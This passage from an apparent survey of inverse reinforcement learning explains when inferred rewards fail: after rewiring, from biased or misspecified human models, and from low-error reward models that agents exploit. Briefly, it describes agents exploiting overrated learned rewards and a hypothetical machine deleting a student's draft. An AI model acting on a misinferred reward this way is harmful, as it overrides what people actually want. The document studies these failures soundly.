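Noise-free comparisons do worst because they give only an order. For example, knowing that someone prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss doesn't tell us whether they prefer a guaranteed draw to a coin toss between winning and losing. All the other types of data are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Most of the problems appear in the last column.

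### A shaped reward in a rewired world

Suppose the expert in the two-button world has the original reward, but the observer's algorithm returns a version of it shaped with potentials of 0 in A and −2 in B. Someone then swaps where the buttons in B lead. Pressing button 1 in B still gives a reward of 1.

| State | Button | True reward | Recovered reward | Led to | Now leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
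| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | A |
| A | 2 | 0 | −1 | B | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | B | A |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | A | B |

Before the swap, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, as shaping guarantees.

After the swap, the best plan is to press button 1 in B, collect 1, return from A with button 2, and repeat. Starting from B, this earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. An agent trained on the recovered reward instead presses button 2 in B forever, which earns 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 under the recovered reward but 0 under the true one.

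The recovered reward fails because it includes an adjustment for where each button used to lead. In B, shaping added 1 for the button that kept the agent there and 2 for the button that moved it away. After the swap, these adjustments are on the wrong buttons, so they no longer cancel out over a path.

A copy of the expert's policy would still press button 2 in A and button 1 in B, which happens to be the best plan in the rewired world. In the earlier example where state A was rewired, the copy earned nothing, while planning with the true reward worked. Inferring a reward helps in a new environment only if the inferred reward is close enough to the true one in the ways that matter there.

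### Rewards for transitions that never happened

If the reward depends on the next state, the shaping terms can change when the buttons' effects change, but the observer then has to decide what reward the expert would receive for going from B to A with button 1, which was impossible in the original environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the data from the old environment place almost no limit on the average rewards in the new one. For any choice of numbers for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward function has exactly those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment and produces the same Q-values as the true reward function in the old one. Data that depend on the reward only through Q-values, including the policies of optimal and soft-optimal experts, therefore can't guarantee good behaviour after such a change.

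Even a small change in how often an action succeeds can lead to wrong behaviour. In the earlier example, button 2 in A reaches B half the time and gives an average reward of 1. The expert could be receiving 1 + k for reaching B and 1 − k for staying in A, for any k. If the button works 60% of the time instead, the average becomes 0.6(1 + k) + 0.4(1 − k) = 1 + 0.2k, which is 101 for k = 500 and −99 for k = −500.

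But these examples need very large rewards. If the observer knows that k lies between −5 and 5, the new average must lie between 0 and 2. The theorem also requires that the reward can vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the theorem no longer applies, but the shaped reward in the table above still fails.

### Which predictions survive

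Economists call a prediction about a changed world a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which counterfactuals an observer can get right without identifying the reward. It assumes that people, like Harold Zurcher, have reasons for their choices that the observer can't see.

If an action becomes unavailable but the others have the same effects as before, any two rewards that fit the person's original behaviour still differ only by potential shaping, so they predict the same new behaviour. The same is true if a known amount, such as a fixed fee, is added to or subtracted from the reward for an action. But if a subsidy pays half of a cost, two rewards that imply different costs also imply different subsidies, so their predictions can differ. Predictions also generally fail when the transition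 probabilities change, or when they concern how one group would behave with another group's preferences.

In one of their examples, firms decide whether to enter or leave a market. An economist who sees only these decisions can't separate the cost of entering, the cost of staying open and the scrap value on leaving, and usually sets one of them to zero. Setting the cost of staying open to zero makes the firms look very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to explain the firms' decisions. This model fits the observed decisions perfectly, but it exaggerates how often firms enter and leave when the economist simulates a subsidy for a percentage of the entry cost. If the economist sets the scrap value to zero instead, the model can even get the direction of the effect wrong.

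Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found the same problem in data on American farmland. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. They used resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected that assumption. The earlier model and theirs agreed on how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, but predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. Using resale prices requires its own assumptions about the land market, but the disagreement alone shows that a good fit to the data did not make a model's prediction about the tax reliable.

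Judging whether a change would make people better off is harder than predicting how they would behave. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues prove that an observer can calculate a change's effect on welfare only if they can predict behaviour after it, and that even then they sometimes can't. For example, an observer who knows everything about a courier's reward except whether the courier enjoys wind can predict the courier's route in a windier climate, but can't say whether the courier would be happier there.

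Data that don't determine a single answer may still narrow it to a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on quantities such as average welfare. An economist can tighten these bounds by adding mild assumptions one at a time.

### Learning rewards that transfer

In machine learning, an influential early attempt at transfer was adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The classifier's score includes a term of the form

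g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb any potential shaping and g can hold the reward itself. The designer then discards h and trains a new agent on g in the new environment.

Fu, Luo and Levine tested this in a simulated maze whose wall had moved and on a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The version in which g depended only on the state transferred well in the maze. It also worked on the robot, though much less well than training on the true reward. Versions in which g could also depend on the action failed in both tests. Both tasks mainly reward getting somewhere, which suits a state-only reward, so the results are weak evidence about experts who care how they get there.

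Transfer doesn't always require such an assumption. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from two environments work in a third if and only if observing the expert in the third would rule out no more candidate rewards. This is again a condition on the rank of a matrix. In a simulated windy grid, experts' behaviour under four wind distributions was enough to train an optimal agent for any other distribution, even though the reward wasn't identifiable. In their model of a firm, rewards inferred from experts facing productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 still predicted behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6.

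The condition assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example where this assumption is misleading. A good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state gives 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the expert goes. In the second, one action in the bad state has a tiny effect, which is enough to identify the reward if the policies are known exactly. But the reverse of the true reward, which penalises the good state, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, an agent trained on this reversed reward loses about 4.81 in reward, nearly as much as it would get from five steps in the good state.

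Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, instead of only asking whether they differ enough. Each environment has a set of reward changes that leave its expert's behaviour the same. These sets are like planes through a common line, the harmless constant, and the angle θ between them shows how much the second environment adds. If each expert is within ε of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

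ε / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem but not on the angle. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. A reward learned from a single expert also has a bound, but only a useful one for environments similar to the expert's. In practice, C can be extremely small when the expert plans far ahead, so these bounds explain what makes transfer hard better than they predict actual losses. In tests on a windy grid, transfer did improve as the difference between the two experts' environments grew.

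In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the expert. After a warm-up, it picks the environment that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. They prove that the error in a new environment has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that doesn't, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

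They compared methods on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method had 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments. The table gives each method's worst loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The first column is for training environments that differed from each other to a similar degree, and the second is for sets in which some were much more distinctive than others.

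| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Infer the reward in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy experts across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Infer the reward, taking environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infer the reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Inferring a reward did worse than copying the expert when the learner had seen only one training environment, as in the rewired two-button world, and did better only when it had seen several. The method worked best without the warm-up that the proof requires. In a further test with mazes, the version without the warm-up often chose mazes with no reachable goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, its behaviour shows that all the places it can reach are equally rewarding.

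Estimation errors can also grow when a reward is transferred from one environment to another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption about average rewards to pick a single candidate reward. The usual method estimates that reward in the old environment and then treats it as known in the new one, which carries over any error. The paper's minimax method instead solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of errors in solving the old environment's equations and leaves only smaller terms, such as the square of the error. Other errors remain, including those from limited data in the new environment. Both methods would give the same answer with unlimited data, so the joint method estimates the chosen reward more precisely but doesn't correct a wrong initial assumption.

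### Low average error and high regret

A learned reward can fail even in the environment where it was learned. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study rewards that are accurate on average over the training data but produce a policy with high regret, which means the policy earns much less than the best one.

Suppose that in the original two-button world, only 1% of the training data show the expert leaving B. A learned reward gives 2 for leaving B instead of 0 and is correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.02. But an agent trained on it will keep moving between A and B to collect the false reward. Starting from B, it earns a true reward of 0 instead of 2. If leaving B makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error falls to 0.002, but the agent behaves just as badly.

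Training a new agent on a learned reward can lead to wrong behaviour because the agent seeks out whatever the reward overrates, however rare it was in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that for a fixed training distribution that covers every state and action, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any level of error above zero, there are training distributions under which the regret can be high. They find similar problems when a penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy. A low error on held-out data from the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

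### Choosing for the worst case

The test for harmless ambiguity gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it treats a trivial disagreement between candidates the same as a disastrous one. They define a loss L(R, x) for making choice x when the true reward is R, and pick the choice whose worst loss is smallest:

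x* = the x that minimises max L(R, x), taking the maximum over all rewards R that fit the data.

The worst loss of x* then measures how inadequate the data are for that use. If it is small, the ambiguity does little harm even though the candidates disagree. Otherwise, the designer must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose an agent starts in B in the rewired two-button world, and only the true and shaped rewards from the earlier table are still possible. For each reward, the loss is how much less the agent earns than it could have.

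| Plan | Loss under the original reward | Loss under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press 1 in B, return from A, repeat | 0 | 2 |
| Press 2 in B forever | 1.33 | 0 |
| Follow the first plan with probability 0.4, otherwise the second | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mixed plan has the smallest worst-case loss, though it isn't the best plan under either reward. If the potentials could be arbitrarily large, every plan would have an unlimited worst-case loss, so the method needs limits on the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli assume rewards lie between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst-case loss can also be too cautious if the worst candidate is very implausible. An observer who can say how plausible each candidate is could minimise the average loss instead.

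In their own simulation, Alice values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An observer who doesn't know these values has to estimate how much more she would enjoy always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the observer can't tell which she would prefer. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An arbitrary answer from that range could be wrong by up to 1.64.

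Lazzati and Metelli point out that many imitation methods already make a robust choice of this kind. A policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does earns what the expert earns under every candidate reward, as long as the environment doesn't change.

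## What if we do not know how the expert turns preferences into actions?

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the expert chooses actions, either by always taking the best one or by taking better ones exponentially more often. People don't reliably do either. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans well would conclude that they wanted to lose sleep and be late. An observer who blames impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine that assumed this might delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again. More likely, the student misjudged how long the work would take.

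Without further assumptions, we cannot infer both the reward and the student's way of planning from the data.

### Behaviour determines only a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the behavioural model a planner. The planner contains all of a person's reasoning, good and bad. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover both the planner p and the reward R.

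They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. The table gives five explanations of the two-button expert, who presses button 2 in A and button 1 in B.

| How the expert chooses | Reward | What the expert wants |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead and takes the best action | 1 for staying in B | To be in B |
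| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for button 2 in A and button 1 in B | To do exactly what it does |
| Presses these buttons whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for button 2 in A and button 1 in B | To do anything else |
| Plans ahead and takes the worst action | −1 for staying in B | To avoid staying in B |

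Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. A second environment helped with a soft-optimal expert but doesn't help here, because an expert who maximises R and one who minimises −R act identically however the buttons are wired.

The ambiguity is also dangerous. Whatever policy a machine follows on the expert's behalf, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. A policy's losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. For example, a machine that copies the expert by staying in B loses nothing if the expert likes staying there, but loses 2 if the expert hates it.

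### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Nobody seriously believes that a chess champion is trying to lose and failing every time. People usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a reward function and a way of turning it into actions, by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

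Given a program for any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour, a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are close to this limit, because a few more lines turn a program for the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. They are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. Putting one minus sign in front of the true reward and another in the true planner also gives a pair that fits, and it is about as simple as the true pair.

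Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy specifies only what people pay, so a pair that also specifies how much of the price is preference and how much is bias contains extra information.

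This is the weakest step, and they present it as a conjecture. A brain presumably produces behaviour from something like goals and reasoning, so the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already contain the true pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. Even a small difference could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But this argument does little to rule out the mirror image, which might be only a few bits longer than the true pair.

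The lengths depend on the programming language, and for any given pair, someone could design a language in which that pair is the shortest. The proofs apply to languages in which simple operations, such as negation, take little code. Changing what counts as simple doesn't help much either. Penalising only the complexity of the reward favours the zero reward, and penalising only the complexity of the planner favours the reward for doing exactly what the expert does.

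### Assumptions and evidence beyond behaviour

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they can't have derived from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

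A machine could use the same assumptions, but people don't agree about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer would have to decide whose judgement to use and when to ask for it.

We could make the weaker assumption that the expert is close to optimal. This rules out explanations in which the expert minimises its reward, but not a reward for doing exactly what the expert does, because the expert is optimal under that reward. We could exclude that reward by requiring the reward to depend only on the state, but this has the risks described earlier.

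Examining the expert's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, either because she wants the money and the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence suggests he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for, and working out the equivalent for a human brain is much harder.

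An observer can also learn the expert's biases from tasks in which it already knows the reward. Shah and colleagues tested this with 12 kinds of simulated expert in 14 × 14 grid worlds, in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One expert was optimal, and the others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or noisy versions of these. A neural network first learned to predict an expert's behaviour from the reward in 7,000 grids. The researchers then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all the experts.

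| How the network modelled the expert | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

As the theorem would lead us to expect, the inferred rewards were almost useless when no rewards were known and the expert was not assumed to be competent (last row).

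Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong model, but planning with a neural network reduced performance. When the expert was optimal, an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. The exact algorithm also recovered at least 87% from every biased expert without noise, but only 9% from a noisy expert that was otherwise optimal. Ignoring bias therefore did little harm in these grids, probably because most biased experts still reached the best square. The experts were all simulated, and each had the same bias in every task. A person's biases may vary between tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

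### When the model is only slightly wrong

Designers are more likely to use a model that is nearly right than one that is upside down. Skalse and Abate study how much damage a small error can do. Let f be the model that the observer assumes and g the expert's real way of choosing, so that each turns a reward function into a policy. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if

f(R′) = g(R) implies d(R′, R) ≤ ε, for all rewards R and R′,

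where d is a distance between reward functions. In other words, any reward that the observer could infer from the expert's behaviour must be within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that f meets the same limit when it is exactly right, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

Ordinary distance is a poor way to compare rewards, because it puts R and 100R far apart although they rank all policies in the same order, and 0.001R and −0.001R close together although they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure called STARC, which replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, scales the results to the same length, and compares them. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A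 reward that doesn't distinguish between policies at all is 0.5 from any reward that does. In their earlier analysis, Skalse and Abate could only classify an inferred reward as right or wrong, but with STARC they can separate small errors from large ones.

Getting the amount of noise wrong is harmless by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward, but getting the kind of noise wrong can matter. Skalse and Abate prove that the soft-optimal model is robust to exactly those experts who act as a soft-optimal expert would under a slightly different reward. Suppose the two-button expert has the original reward of 1 for staying in B, but its finger slips on a quarter of all presses. An observer who assumes a soft-optimal expert will infer a reward at a distance of about 0.31 from the original. Under the inferred reward, always switching is as good as never moving, but under the original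 reward, always switching earns 0 and never moving earns 1 on average.

An error in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose the two-button expert is optimal with a discount factor of 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.49. One reward that fits the expert's behaviour under this assumption is 0 for staying in A, 98 for moving to B, −101 for staying in B and −200 for leaving B. The table gives the value of each action under this reward for both discount factors.

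| State | Button | Value at 0.49 | Value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (stay) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 2 (move) | 1.0 | −2 |
| B | 1 (stay) | −198.0 | −201 |
| B | 2 (leave) | −199.5 | −200 |

The expert's actions are optimal for the inferred reward at a discount factor of 0.49, but at the correct value of 0.5 the opposite action is best in both states, so an agent trained on this reward would go to A and stay there. This happens because the reward includes shaping with a potential of 200 in B, calculated for a discount factor of 0.49. At 0.5 the shaping no longer cancels, and it leaves a penalty of 2 for every step that ends in B. The distance between the inferred reward and the true one is about 0.86.

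Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, causes this problem as long as actions affect where the expert goes. The observer then cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 with either the optimal or the soft-optimal model, and could get 0.5 by guessing that the expert is indifferent to everything. Any error in the transition probabilities has the same effect if rewards can depend on the next state, as in the earlier example of the unreliable button.

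Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the sign of the inferred reward. A soft-optimal expert who receives 0.01 for staying in B behaves almost exactly like one who receives −0.01. With λ = 1, their button frequencies differ by less than one percentage point, but the two rewards make opposite behaviour optimal in B.

These theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad candidate breaks the guarantee. In the discount factor example, an observer who knew that the reward depended only on the state would never have considered the harmful candidate. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results, if the true reward is among those that remain. STARC also doesn't measure how strong the expert's preferences are. Reversing a tiny preference counts as a total failure, even though an expert who barely prefers B would lose very little.

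### People who change their minds as a reward approaches

The discount factor is a simplification, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. Shah and colleagues give the standard counterexample. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, some of them prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. No constant discount factor can explain this switch, because the extra day would shrink the $110 by the same proportion both times.

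Hyperbolic discounting explains the reversal. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 0.2, $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so the discounter prefers the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is worth only $91.67, so the discounter takes the $100.

An observer who sees only the second choice and assumes a constant discount factor will conclude that the factor is at most 100/110, or about 0.91 per day. Over 30 days this compounds to less than 0.06, so the observer will infer that the person values $100 in a month at less than $6 instead of $14.29.

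Behaviour also depends on whether people foresee that they will change their minds. In one of Shah and colleagues' grids, a naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward, passes a small one and stops there. A sophisticated one expects this temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route that avoids the small reward. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor might conclude that the naive agent prefers the small reward and the sophisticated agent dislikes it, although both have the same reward function.

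Knowing exactly how the expert discounts doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of agents who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. The behaviour of a soft-optimal expert with a constant discount factor does contain enough to identify an optimal policy for its own environment. It is also unclear which policy is "correct" for someone who prefers $110 when choosing in advance but $100 on the day, because an observer has to decide which preference counts and the choices alone can't settle that.

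But a known bias can sometimes make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on reward inference, describes someone choosing between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we learn nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can tell which one that is.

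### Wrong beliefs and overlooked options

An expert with mistaken beliefs, like the one who thought the buttons in A were swapped, can plan perfectly and still choose badly. An observer who knows the reward may be able to infer those beliefs from the expert's choices.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. A player can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players play as well as they can, every direction should give the server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server could gain by using the better direction more often. For most of the top players they studied, the chances differed between directions. They calculated that the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%,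 as long as Djokovic didn't adapt.

Anderson and colleagues then compared models in which servers look ahead by one serve, one point or the whole game. The one-point model usually fitted best. In that model, servers choose almost as well as possible given their beliefs, but they are wrong about how likely each serve is to succeed. Rawat and Rust explain that these beliefs can be identified because the reward is known and the model restricts the form they can take. If the reward were unknown, the same serves could come from a player with accurate beliefs who likes serving in certain directions.

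Asking the players where they were aiming might not have helped. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players named their targets. These targets were riskier than was best for players of their accuracy, but their serves landed around safer points, much closer to the best ones. Relying on the stated targets would have made the players seem worse at choosing where to serve than they were.

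People also fail to notice some of their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design stands out, without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

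In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about which options a person was choosing from often didn't change what the robot did. They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Real mistakes may not balance like this, since designers seem more likely to overestimate what people notice than to underestimate it.

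The worst errors occurred when only the robot knew about the best option and the person had also considered options that the robot hadn't. The person can then pick the best option they know of, which the robot takes for the worst one available, so the robot infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants. Even a small oversight can cause a large error. In one test, a simulated person considered only paths that ended at a goal, so it demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected a path that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, and it inferred a badly wrong reward.

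### Learning from experts who are known to be imperfect

An observer who can't model an expert's mistakes may still be able to put an upper bound on their size. Kim and colleagues set such a bound for each expert and keep only the rewards under which no expert's mistakes exceed its bound.

An imperfect expert's behaviour can rule out rewards that an optimal expert's can't. In the earlier two-button example, the expert was optimal under both candidate rewards, so no amount of optimal behaviour could distinguish them. Always switching, however, loses 1 under one candidate and 4 under the other. If a second expert always switches, and the observer knows that it loses at most 2, the observer can rule out the candidate under which it would lose 4.

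Kim and colleagues prove that a group of imperfect experts can be enough to narrow the candidates to rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal or nearly optimal, even if none of the experts is close to optimal. For this to work, at least one expert must exceed its stated limit under each seriously wrong reward, so the limits must be fairly tight as well as correct.

They also construct cases in which two standard methods, fitting a noise model to each expert and learning from a ranking of the experts, keep a substantial error while theirs has almost none. Methods that fit a noise model tend to give a high reward to whatever experts do often, including their habitual mistakes. These cases show that the failure is possible, but not that it is common.

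Someone still has to supply the limits. A single number for each expert is easier to estimate than a full theory of the expert's mistakes, but it is a normative assumption too. The observer needs an independent way to judge how good the experts are, because this can't be worked out from their behaviour alone.

### Would better models of people be enough?

The pessimistic case predates the theorems. According to Shah and colleagues, Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that even unlimited data cannot rule out alternative explanations, because a preference or a bias could account for the same behaviour. They also cite a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans for the point that a wrong model of human error can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

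Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how people's preferences produce behaviour will ever be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. They therefore want to know how accurate a model has to be before its conclusions are reliable. If a mostly accurate model gave a mostly accurate reward, psychologists and machine learning researchers could improve the models step by step, but if tiny errors could still ruin the result, that work might never guarantee an accurate reward.

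In a 2021 study cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology. They found that wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the models less wrong reduced these errors. This is compatible with the theorems, because a method can improve on average while its worst case stays just as bad. Shah and colleagues expect progress to come from a compromise in which designers build in known human biases and use data to learn the rest.

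This is more reassuring for some uses than for others. A company that recommends driving routes can test whether a better model of drivers leads to better recommendations, and correct the mistakes that remain. That is much harder when a machine acts on inferred preferences and nobody can easily check the outcome. For such cases, Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and using training methods that allow for possible errors in the reward.

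## Can comparisons or a hand-written reward replace demonstrations?

Someone who can't fly a helicopter can often tell which of two flights was better. Such comparisons are a second source of evidence about a reward. To interpret them, the observer needs a model of how people judge behaviour, but not of how they plan it. A hand-written reward function is a third source, even if parts of it are wrong.

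### What a judge's mistakes reveal

In the usual arrangement, a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. Let G₁ and G₂ be the total discounted rewards of the two recordings. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person picks the first with probability

p = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)), and therefore G₁ − G₂ = log(p / (1 − p)).

This is the soft-optimal expert's formula applied to a choice between two recordings, with a noise scale of 1. If the judge picks the first recording 50% of the time, the two are equally good. If the judge picks it 73% of the time, it is better by 1, and at 88% it is better by 2.

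Large gaps are harder to measure, as they were with the soft-optimal expert, because the judge rarely picks the worse recording. It helps to include recordings of intermediate quality, measure the smaller gaps and sum them.

A judge who never makes mistakes always picks the better recording, whether the gap in reward is 0.01 or 100, so the comparisons give only an order. Suppose a courier can take a main road and always arrive an hour late, or take a shortcut with equal chances of delivering the parcel on time or the next day. The table gives two rewards that rank these three outcomes identically.

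| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | 10 |
| An hour late (main road) | 8 | 2 |
| Next day | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the shortcut | 5 | 5 |

The courier should take the main road under the first reward and the shortcut under the second. No number of error-free comparisons between the three outcomes can show which reward is right, but comparisons between gambles can. For example, if the judge is indifferent between the two routes when the shortcut works 80% of the time, being an hour late is worth 8.

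The noisy judge is more informative only if the observer knows the form of the noise, as the expert whose finger slipped showed.

### Whole recordings and fragments

Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited comparisons. The comparisons can be between whole recordings, which begin in one of the environment's starting states and continue indefinitely, or between fragments, which can begin and end anywhere.

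| Comparisons | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy, between whole recordings | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noise-free, between fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions and the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
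| Noise-free, between whole recordings | At least the scale and everything that noisy comparisons of whole recordings leave open |

Fragments are more informative than whole recordings because they stop early. Over a whole recording, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. In a fragment, the potential of the last state also remains, so the effect of shaping on the total also depends on where the fragment ends.

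In the two-button world, a soft-optimal expert's behaviour couldn't show whether the expert likes pressing certain buttons or likes being in B, but comparisons of single presses can. Suppose a judge who shares the expert's reward compares one press of button 1 in B with one press of button 2 in A. If the judge likes pressing certain buttons, both presses are worth −0.29 and the answers split evenly. If the judge likes being in B, the presses are worth 0.71 and −1.29, and 88% of the answers favour the press in B. Comparing whole recordings that all start in A wouldn't help, because every such recording has the same total under both rewards.

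The result for fragments, though, relies on comparisons with an empty fragment to determine even the constant. It is hard to know what a person would mean by preferring one second of driving to no driving at all.

People may also judge a fragment by where it leads. Under the original reward, staying in A and moving to B both give 0, so a model based on summed rewards predicts an even split. A person who knows that B is the good state will probably prefer the move. Suppose this person scores each press by how far its Q-value falls short of the best one in that state. The scores for staying and moving are −0.5 and 0 in A, and 0 and −1.5 in B. An observer who mistakes these scores for rewards will infer the shaped reward from the earlier potential-shaping example. That reward is harmless in this environment but may fail in a rewired one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning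 to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues' finding that a model based on these shortfalls, called regret, has better identifiability properties than one based on summed rewards.

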